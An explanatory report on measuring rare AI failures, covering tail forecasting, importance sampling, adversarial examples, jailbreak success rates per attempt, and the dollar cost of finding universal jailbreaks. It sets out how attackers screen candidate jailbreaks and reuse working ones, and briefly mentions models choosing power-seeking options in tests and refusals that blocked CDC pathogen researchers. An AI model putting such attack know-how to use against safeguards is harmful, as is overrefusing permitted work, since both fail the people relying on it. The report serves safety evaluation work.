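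OpenAI builds these tests from conversations that its models are likely to handle badly. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader found that the updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91%, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* warns that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic, so the 9% failure rate doesn't mean that ChatGPT fails 9% of suicidal users. The test still helps OpenAI notice when the model gets worse at these conversations, which would barely change the average rating from all users.

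## Rare failures at the scale of deployment

OpenAI could estimate how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning because those conversations had already happened. Before a release, a developer has only its tests, and a test of 1,000 requests may include none of the failures that occur in ten million requests.

Suppose a model fails on a share p of requests, and n requests arrive independently. The formula for pass@k, with failures in place of successes, gives:

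chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of n requests fails with probability p, the expected number of failures is n × p. With a failure rate of one in a million and a million requests, the expected number is one, but the chance of at least one failure is only 63%, because sometimes there are two or more. Over ten million requests, the chance of at least one failure rises to 99.995%.

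For a given number of requests, the expected number of failures depends only on the average failure rate, but no test of ordinary size can measure a rate as low as one in a million. At that rate, about 999 of every 1,000 tests with 1,000 requests each will find no failures.

When a test produces no failures, statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the true failure rate could still be. If the true rate is r, the probability of seeing no failures in n requests is (1 − r)^n, which is close to e^(−rn). This probability is about 5% when r is 3/n and lower when r is higher, so 3/n is the usual 95% upper limit on the rate. After 1,000 requests without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures in ten million uses. To rule out a rate above one in a million at the same confidence level, a developer needs three million requests without a failure.

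Measuring a rare failure rate takes even more runs than ruling one out. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about ten million runs. They also point out that models with near-perfect scores can differ greatly in how often they fail. Over a million requests, a model that is right 99.9% of the time fails 1,000 times, while one that is right 99.999% of the time fails ten times.

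### Asking the same thing 10,000 times

Many safety tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token and so gives the same answer every time. Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, so a model that refuses a harmful request under greedy decoding may still comply once in every few thousand tries.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often this happens. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without any tricks to get past their safety training. For each request, they took one greedy answer and 10,000 randomly sampled ones. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

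| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 looks only slightly safer than Llama-3.1-8B on greedy answers, but the gap is very wide after 10,000 samples. The ranking can also change. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples per request.

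A request that gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries counts as much toward the 74.0% as one that gets it half the time, so the figure doesn't mean that Llama-3.1-8B usually complies. The risk from a single request is much smaller than the last column suggests, but that column is closer to what a company with millions of users should worry about.

Mistakes by the judge could inflate these figures. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would get at least one flag even if the model never gave a harmful answer. But a constant rate of false alarms can't explain the whole table. Only 17.9% of requests were flagged for Olmo-3-7B, so the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of its answers. At that rate, false alarms would have flagged only about 18% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B. For false alarms alone to produce the difference, the judge would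 have to wrongly flag Llama's answers much more often than Olmo's.

The chance of a harmful answer also depends on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 requests, and found that rewording could change this chance by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Trying more wordings can only raise this maximum, so a developer would like to know how high it will go once millions of people are writing their own requests.

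### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast rare failures in deployment from a small test. They start from the elicitation probability, the chance that a fixed query produces a given behaviour when the model is sampled once. A model can pass a single test on each of two queries even if this probability is 2% for one query and one in a billion for the other. Measuring the probability shows which query is more likely to produce the behaviour.

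They use it to define three kinds of risk for a set of n queries:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen level.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities.

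The table compares two sets of 10,000 queries.

| | One very risky query | Many slightly risky queries |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probabilities | 50% for one query, zero for the rest | 0.007% for every query |
| Average | 0.005% | 0.007% |
| Worst-query risk | 50% | 0.007% |
| Behaviour frequency above a level of 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Aggregate risk | 50% | about 50% |

The two sets have close averages and practically equal aggregate risks, but they need different repairs. A developer could remove most of the danger in the first set by finding one query, but the second set has no such query.

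Jones and colleagues forecast these risks using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. For the Gumbel shape, the logarithm of the share of results above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
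2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which increases with p and makes tiny probabilities easier to compare.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of about 1,000 queries, the highest score stands for the top 1 in 1,000, the second highest for the top 2 in 1,000, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithms of these shares.
5. Extend the line to the top 1 in n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

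On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose that probability is 10^−8 for the worst query in 100 and 10^−4 for the worst in 1,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the probability should be 10^−2 for the worst query in 10,000 and 10^−1, or 10%, for the worst in 100,000. Running each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly not have elicited the behavior.

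Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel-tail method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. They compared it with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores and forecasts the extremes from their mean and spread. The Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten worst queries. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

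| | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Average error for behaviour frequency, from 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Average error for aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Forecasts of worst-query risk that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The baseline was worse on every measure and usually underestimated the risk. Its average error for behaviour frequency rose from 3.31 to 4.04 when the test expanded from 100 queries to 1,000, so more data about typical queries did not help it predict extreme ones.

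The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives a higher figure, 86%, for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. If 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these large misses probably involved probabilities too small to matter, because the average absolute error was under two percentage points.

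The method also worked on misaligned actions, such as a model choosing to gain power in a multiple-choice question. Its average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. But a developer most needs a forecast when no query in the test has yet made the bad choice more likely than not. In those cases the method's error was 0.14 and the baseline's was 0.18, so the method's advantage was smaller.

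Most of the experiments on dangerous information measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which is easy to calculate but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword indicating the dangerous information. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would elicit that information with a probability above 50%. In all these experiments, the deployment was at most 1,000 times the size of the test. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would have to extend the line twice as far on a logarithmic scale, and nobody has checked how well that works.

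### When the test lacks a kind of request

The line can also fail if deployment includes a kind of request that the test does not. Suppose one request in 10,000 is of a kind the model handles very badly. A test of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of containing none of these, but ten million uses will include about 1,000. The ten highest test scores will usually come from ordinary requests, so the forecast will cover only the worst ordinary requests and may be far too low.

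Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that forecasts on real prompts were too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. They took prompts with a toxicity label from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word.

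By contrast, Jones and colleagues' forecasts of worst-query risk were more often too high than too low. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute this tendency to how the method places the top scores. It treats the highest of about 1,000 scores as the top 1 in 1,000, but by Jensen's inequality that score is, on average, rarer than 1 in 1,000 on the logarithmic scale used for the fit. A kind of request missing from the sample pushes the error toward a forecast that is too low, as does a tail that rises faster than the fitted line. So a developer can't correct the forecast by always adding or subtracting the same margin.

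If a model's behaviour on common requests reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, fitting a better curve won't improve the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model to make the existing forecast accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of training requests at random into a small part, which represents the test, and a large part, which represents deployment. They use the small part to forecast the highest scores in the large part, and train the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast.

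The danger is that a model could make its worst failures predictable by failing more often. In one run without the usual protections, the squared error on new requests fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method prevents this by using a score in training only when doing so would lower that score.

In the main experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised against the model, so a test of 44 prompts would include none of them about 87% of the time. Training for predictability cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training on the same prompts cut it by a factor of less than 6, as did correcting the forecast afterwards without changing the model. Training for predictability also reduced the highest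 chance of a leak by about as much as ordinary safety training did.

The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In a simple game where an agent must avoid traps, the method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training to play well cut it by a factor of 15. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a version of the method designed to change the model as little as possible cut the error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

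The largest model trained in the study had eight billion parameters, and the new tests contained only kinds of request also found in the training data. The method therefore looks useful for a developer who already has examples of a rare kind of failure and needs many forecasts from small tests, but it gives little reassurance about kinds of request that nobody has collected.

### Measuring rare failures directly

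Testers can sometimes measure how often a rare failure happens instead of forecasting it. With importance sampling, they test the cases most likely to fail far more often than those cases would normally come up, then give those results less weight to compensate.

Suppose a template produces 1,000 equally likely maths problems. A model gets one of them wrong half the time and always gets the others right, so its failure rate is 0.05%. A tester who runs 1,000 problems at random will see no failures 61% of the time. If the tester instead uses half the runs on the bad problem, about 250 will fail. The bad problem came up 500 times as often as it would in random testing, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimated rate is 250/500 divided by 1,000, which is 0.05%. For the same number of runs, the standard error falls from 141% of the true rate to about 5%.

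If a case x normally comes up with probability P(x) and the tester picks it with probability Q(x), each failure on x counts as P(x)/Q(x). The estimated failure rate is correct on average as long as the tester has some chance of picking every case that could fail.

This tester already knew which problem was bad. Kim and colleagues find such problems with the cross-entropy method. They start with random problems from a template whose names and numbers can vary, note which values appear in the failures, and make those values more likely in the next round. After ten rounds, they mix the resulting distribution with the original one so that every problem can still be selected. Then they estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

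The method depends on failures being concentrated in a few kinds of problem, as they often were in these experiments. On one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, came from problems containing the fraction 2/7. On another, 86% of the failures of a small Qwen maths model came from problems with one cup of water, where the model tended to convert cups into teaspoons without being asked.

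The largest reduction in the number of runs needed for the same precision was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. For the other combinations of model and template, the reductions ranged from nothing to about 17-fold. The 156-fold reduction came when the model answered each problem 16 times and took a majority vote. With only four answers per vote, the reduction on the same template was 1.06-fold. Voting removes random errors and leaves the mistakes that a model makes consistently, which are easier to locate.

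With these estimates, Kim and colleagues could distinguish between models that all looked perfect. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of problems and the Qwen model on 0.061%, about 2.4 times as often, although both were over 99.9% accurate. For some combinations of model and template, they found no failures in a million runs, so they could give only an upper limit of 5.3 in a million on the failure rate. This limit comes from the same calculation as the rule of three, with a stricter confidence level.

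Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers to one fixed request. They draw answers from a version of the model that is more likely to give harmful ones, then weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. With 500 samples, they could estimate chances of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internal parameters, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

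Importance sampling also needs to find at least some failures. ARC, a research group that studies how to estimate very small probabilities, compared it with extrapolation on tiny language models, using outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling was more accurate. But it would fail in another example ARC gives, where a model outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, yet the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. A model that misbehaved only after a secret cue could be just as hard to catch by searching for failures.

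Schwarzer and Niekum instead object that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous. This risk seems more serious for an agent with access to real systems than for a model whose answers stay on a test server.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, measure how often a harmful behaviour occurs in a series of models that range from a less safe variant towards the original. They found that the logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line along this series, so they extend the line to the original model to forecast its rate. If the rate falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1% in equal steps, and the original is three steps further on, the forecast is one in a million.

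They tested this on Qwen 3 4B by picking out, from harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100, those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. The method did as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs. It also beat importance sampling, though their version drew answers straight from the less safe model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found to reduce the error. The result shows that the method ranks requests well, which is easier than estimating each rate accurately. The straight line was observed in one model and may not hold for others.

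### Does the shape of the tail add anything?

Zhou (2026) looked for a difference between models in the shape of their tails in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* and did not find one. Tail shape describes how quickly results become rarer as they become more extreme. A difference would matter because two models could have the same average and equally bad results in their worst tenth, yet one might be much more likely to produce something far worse.

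Zhou had four open models continue prompts from a standard toxicity benchmark and scored the continuations with an automatic classifier. Zhou measured the shape of the tail with the tail index, which is zero for a tail that thins out exponentially, positive for a heavier tail and negative for a tail with a hard upper limit.

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index by 0.28, nearly three times the smallest difference Zhou considered worth reporting. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The estimate uses only the most toxic 5% of replies, so the pilot relied on just 100 replies per condition. The pilot's fit had nevertheless passed a standard check. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.10 would take at least 1,570 replies from that most toxic 5% in each condition.

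The larger experiment produced two more misleading results. The tails at first looked very heavy, with an index of about 0.9 to 1.2, because the classifier's scores can't go above 1 and many toxic replies scored just below that limit. After Zhou converted the scores to a scale with no limit, the index was close to zero for all four models. One pair of models then seemed to differ clearly when Zhou counted the worst 3% of replies as the tail, but not at nearby cut-offs.

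None of the six pairs of models showed a reliable difference in shape beyond what the mean and the average of the worst tenth captured. This is only weak evidence that shape never matters, because just one pair was similar enough on both measures for a fair comparison. That pair's difference was 0.095, just below the 0.10 minimum, and Zhou's procedure would detect a true difference of 0.10 only 46% of the time. The pilot is much stronger evidence that small samples can produce false differences.

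Zhou's results partly support the method of Jones and colleagues, which assumes a Gumbel-shaped tail (one with an index of zero). But the results also give a reason to distrust any single forecast, because a slope estimated from ten points will typically be off by about a third even if the tail is perfectly straight. Jones and colleagues did compare their forecasts with thousands of new queries, which is a better check than how well the line fits the test results.

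### Judges, independence and the choice of requests

All these estimates depend on recognising failures correctly. When failures are rare, a judge's false alarms can far outnumber the real cases, as with the software that looks for ChatGPT users in distress. People can read the flagged answers and remove the false alarms, but they won't see the failures that the judge missed. If the judge misses half of the failures, the estimated rate will be half the true one, a small error compared with those of the forecasts. Missing a whole kind of failure causes a large error.

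The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose a developer's 1,000 tests are 100 requests in ten near-identical versions each, and the model treats all ten versions alike. The developer has only 100 independent results, so a test with no failures leaves a failure rate of up to 3% possible instead of 0.3%. Broadwater (2026) similarly warns in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* that when the same prompt is run many times, shared conditions on a company's servers may make the answers resemble each other, which would make the margins of error too narrow.

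Failures in deployment can be correlated too. If a model fails only when a popular app sends it one particular instruction, it may go a year without failing and then fail thousands of times in an afternoon. The expected number of failures can be the same as when they are scattered, but 1 − (1 − p)^n no longer gives the chance of at least one failure, because it assumes that failures are independent.

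The hardest assumption to satisfy is that test requests come from the same source as deployment requests. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) stress that the probability of a rare behaviour is meaningful only for a stated distribution of prompts. They generate prompts from a precisely defined artificial distribution, which allows a fair comparison between models, but they warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour will occur in real use.

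*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI researchers took past conversations, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply, to estimate how often it would misbehave after release. They studied the method on four releases in the GPT-5 series. The requests are realistic, but the rule of three still applies, and Eshra and colleagues point out that the method loses precision when failures are very rare.

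Old conversations also can't include what people will ask once they have a more capable model. Jones and colleagues did not test whether their forecasts hold when requests change. When Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the worst password leak from only the mildest family of prompts, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Attackers are likely to cause larger errors, because they keep changing their requests until one works.

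## Attackers who choose the worst case

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in reply to one in a million of the requests people ordinarily send. Most people will never see such a reply, but someone who wants the instructions will keep rewriting a request until the chatbot provides them. The risk from that person depends on whether a request that works exists and how hard it is to find, not on how rarely ordinary people write it.

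Let f(x) be the chance that the model fails on input x. A tester could try to estimate either of two things:

average-case failure = the mean of f(x) over inputs drawn from ordinary use

worst-case failure = the highest f(x) among all the inputs the attacker can reach

An input that makes up a billionth of ordinary use barely affects the average risk, but it can determine the worst case. Making the model safer on every other input would lower the average and leave the worst case unchanged. Jones and colleagues also forecast a maximum, the risk of the worst query, but only among queries drawn at random. An attacker can learn from each refusal, so they will often find a worse query than random sampling would in the same number of tries.

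### Image classifiers that failed stronger tests

Researchers studied this problem in image classifiers for years before chatbots were common. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes too small for people to notice could make a network misidentify a photograph. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to cause an error like this. Testers usually limit how much the attacker may change each pixel, then estimate:

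failure under attack = the mean, over ordinary pictures x, of the highest f(x + d) for any change d within the limit

This combines the two objectives, because the pictures come from ordinary use but the attacker picks the worst change to each one.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) measured how attacks affect accuracy on small photographs in ten categories. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The table gives the accuracy of one network design after three kinds of training.

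| Training | Ordinary pictures | Quick attack | Thorough attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Against the quick attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Against the thorough attack | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

A network trained against the quick attack correctly classified 95.1% of the pictures altered by that attack and none of those altered by the thorough attack. It had learned to resist one way of searching for harmful changes, but the thorough attack could still find them.

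Many published defences had the same weakness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine new defences from one conference, broke six completely and partly broke a seventh. Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues) got past 13 more, whose designers had tried to test them against attacks tailored to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attack success rates above 90% against most of 12 defences for language models, although most of the original tests had found rates near zero.

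Testing a model with attacks gives only a lower bound on its vulnerability. If a tester's best attack works on 5% of inputs, the true worst-case failure rate is at least 5% and could be 100%. Testing more items narrows the margin of error around an average score from both sides, but trying more attacks can only raise the lower bound. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly says that security benchmarks have to keep changing because real attackers tailor their methods to each target.

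### Low break rates and many attempts

A jailbreak is an input that gets past a language model's safeguards. The simplest measure of vulnerability is the attack success rate per attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes this rate for 54 models, using attacks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. The security company launched the tracker on 1 December 2026 with results for models released in November, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The last two columns of the table, which are not Gray Swan's, show what would follow for biology if attempts were independent.

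| Model | Chemical, per attempt | Biological, per attempt | Biological, within 10 attempts | Biological, within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 25% | 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 29% | 97% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 47% | 99.8% |

The within-k columns use the pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k. Astra's rate per attempt is less than half of Neon's, but an attacker who tries 100 times would probably get past either.

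Real attempts are not independent, which can greatly change an attacker's chance of success. If the safeguards always fail on 2.9% of requests and never on the rest, an attacker with one particular request still has only a 2.9% chance after 100 tries. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, gives results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been similar within ten, at 38%, but 99% within 100. Some targets were evidently much harder than others, so later attempts added less than independence would predict.

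Gray Swan's public contests also suggest that attempts are not independent. In the contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, break rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan's contest totals list 4,508 testers, 5.7 million messages and 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per message. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance, someone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of at least one break. The average tester sent about 1,260, yet only 26% of testers ever had a break. This may be partly because many people sent only a few messages. But the 1,179 successful testers averaged 133 breaks each, so someone who found an attack that worked could probably reuse it.

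An attacker who learns from each refusal can also succeed more often than the formula predicts. So the per-attempt rate alone doesn't give a reliable upper or lower limit on what a persistent attacker will achieve. Testers have to measure success within k attempts directly, and say whether the attacker could change methods between attempts.

A low success rate per attempt protects much better if the company can catch people trying. Suppose each failed attempt has a 10% chance of getting the attacker banned for good. With a 2.9% chance of success per attempt, the attacker succeeds before being banned 23% of the time. If the chance of a ban is only 1%, that rises to 75%. An attacker who can open new accounts can start again after each ban.

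(These rates also depend on what a tester counts. In Gray Swan's contests an attempt is one message, while its weapons benchmarks include attacks that take several turns. The tracker's overview doesn't define how harmful an answer must be to count as a break.)

### The price of a reliable break

Someone planning an attack will have many questions, so a single lucky answer may be of little use to them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The team, from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, tested four models in July 2026 on 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains.

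An answer counted as a break only if three automated checks found that it substantially complied with the request, stayed on the attacker's goal and contained at least about half of the harmful details listed for that request. Timm and colleagues built 1,000 attacks by combining known methods at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, then on 24 if it worked on at least half, and on all 72 if it again worked on at least half.

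| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average spending per random one found | $58 | $278 | none found | none found |
| Estimated cost to find and confirm one, outside biology | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

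Testing a model with ordinary requests can give a misleading picture of how it responds to attackers. When Timm and colleagues made 360 requests directly, ten times each, Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of them, or 4%. But for an average of $58, they could find a method that worked on three quarters or more of the requests in at least one domain.

The expert's attacks were also far more likely to work than the random ones. Against Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of random attacks. But the two sets of success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of domain with Grok or Gemini. For these models, random testing was a good guide to which safeguards an expert would break most easily, but it greatly understated how often the expert would succeed.

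FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that Grok and Gemini "each broke for under $300". This is the average spending per jailbreak found. The estimated cost to find and confirm one is above $300 for Gemini in every domain. That estimate is roughly a product:

expected cost ≈ price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried before one works

Suppose a query costs 10 cents and one candidate attack in 50 is universal. Timm and colleagues calculate that an attacker needs 103 queries to be confident that a candidate is reliable, so testing every candidate fully would cost about $515. An attacker who first tries each candidate on eight requests, and continues with only the most promising tenth, averages about 17.5 queries per candidate and spends about $88.

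Timm and colleagues then raise the estimate if the successful attacks closely resemble each other, reasoning that many variants of one method amount to a single weakness. This correction is debatable, because if 60 of 1,000 candidates work, an attacker drawing from them at random will find one just as quickly whether or not the 60 are alike. The correction makes more sense for an attacker with a different collection of methods, which might not include that one. Changing the other assumptions changed the dollar figures but not the order of the models.

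The figure of over $14,200 comes from the rule of three, which here gives a lower limit on the expected cost of finding a universal jailbreak by the same kind of search. It is weak evidence of the cost to an attacker who searches differently. Timm and colleagues left out the often stronger methods that adapt to a model's replies, and both FAR.AI documents warn that passing does not make a model secure.

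The automated checks probably made all four models look somewhat safer than they are. In a sample of 600 answers, the checks missed 23.6% of the breaks that people identified. If they missed that share everywhere, an attack would have to work on 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology they missed a third, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67%. The lack of recorded universal jailbreaks in biology is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. But the same testing recorded ten for the older Grok 4.3, and filters on all four models blocked at least 80% of plain biology requests before the model could answer, so the biology safeguards probably are stronger.

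The test also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, including those in Gray Swan's table, so the dollar figures apply to the summer of 2026.

### The weakest model within reach

An attacker who fails with one model can try another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that security across the whole industry therefore depends heavily on the weakest frontier models that people can reach. On this view, the cost of misuse is the minimum over models:

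cost of misuse = the lowest cost to break any available model that is capable enough to help

If Anthropic made Fable ten times as expensive to break, the average cost of breaking the four models would rise, but an attacker who could use Grok would still pay about $58.

The argument applies only to models that are "capable enough". A model with no safeguards poses little extra risk if it provides no more information than a library book. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months. During those months, the strongest closed models may be the only ones that can help attackers with some tasks, so their safeguards matter even if those of every older model are easy to break.

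This protection is temporary, though, and capable models can have weak safeguards. The security company F5 reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, ranked fourth of 31 on capability and 24th on a security index. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it after someone finds a jailbreak.

The weakest model also differs from one kind of misuse to another. Grok 4.5 was the easiest to break in four of FAR.AI's domains, but none of the four models broke in biology. An attacker also may not know which model is weakest. Each failed attempt takes time and may attract attention, as FAR.AI acknowledges, so strong safeguards on most models can stop some people before they reach a weak one. The weakest model's safeguards therefore predict the success of a patient, well-informed attacker better than that of an impulsive one.

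### How much effort to assume

Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that AISI had broken every frontier system it tested. A worst-case test that checks only whether a jailbreak exists would therefore give all of these systems the same result, and wouldn't help a buyer choose between them.

The differences were in the effort required. Getting past safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Within six months, the time needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. Davies credits engineering work, since a model's capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, was also fairly pessimistic about defences until recently.

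The usual answer is to state an attacker budget and measure the worst case within it:

worst case at budget B = the highest f(x) among the inputs that an attacker with budget B can find

The attacker's budget can be a limit on pixel changes, attempts, hours of expert work or dollars. It should also cover skill and access, because FAR.AI's expert succeeded much more often than its random search. Reporting several budgets is better than reporting one, because a model that resists for ten minutes may not resist for ten hours. Reporting only one also lets developers tune a defence to that budget, much as the image classifier learned to resist only the quick attack.

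The right budget depends on who the attackers are judged to be. A shop worried about bored customers might assume 20 attempts and no expertise, but a company guarding against a state's weapons programme would have to assume months of expert work. Evaluators don't agree on what to assume, even for the most serious cases. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between models.

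An attacker's access to a model determines which layers of safeguards they face. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early version of Astra, with its separate biology filters switched off, rarely refused the requests in one test. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. All of these results are for the same underlying model, so a break rate applies to a particular configuration. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a safety index that tests closed models through their developers' own services. It tests open-weight models without separate filters, because a motivated attacker could run them that way.

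A model can get the best possible worst-case score by refusing every request. Artificial Analysis therefore combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. That average can help a buyer choose, but it can stay high even if one method reliably gets past the safeguards. Refusing too much also hinders legitimate work. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak.

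## Deciding whether a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold

Safeguards matter most when a model without them could help someone do serious harm. AI companies therefore set dangerous-capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. No company can directly test what people could do with a model, because it would have to give the model to would-be attackers and see what happened. Companies instead test the model on substitute tasks, and then have to judge from the scores whether it has crossed a threshold.

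### How the companies word their thresholds

In 2023, Anthropic adopted a framework that tied each level of capability to fixed safeguards, and it promised to pause if it couldn't provide them in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, notes that frameworks like this later became a basis for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a weaker promise. It requires Anthropic to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including which thresholds it thinks they have crossed. But Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

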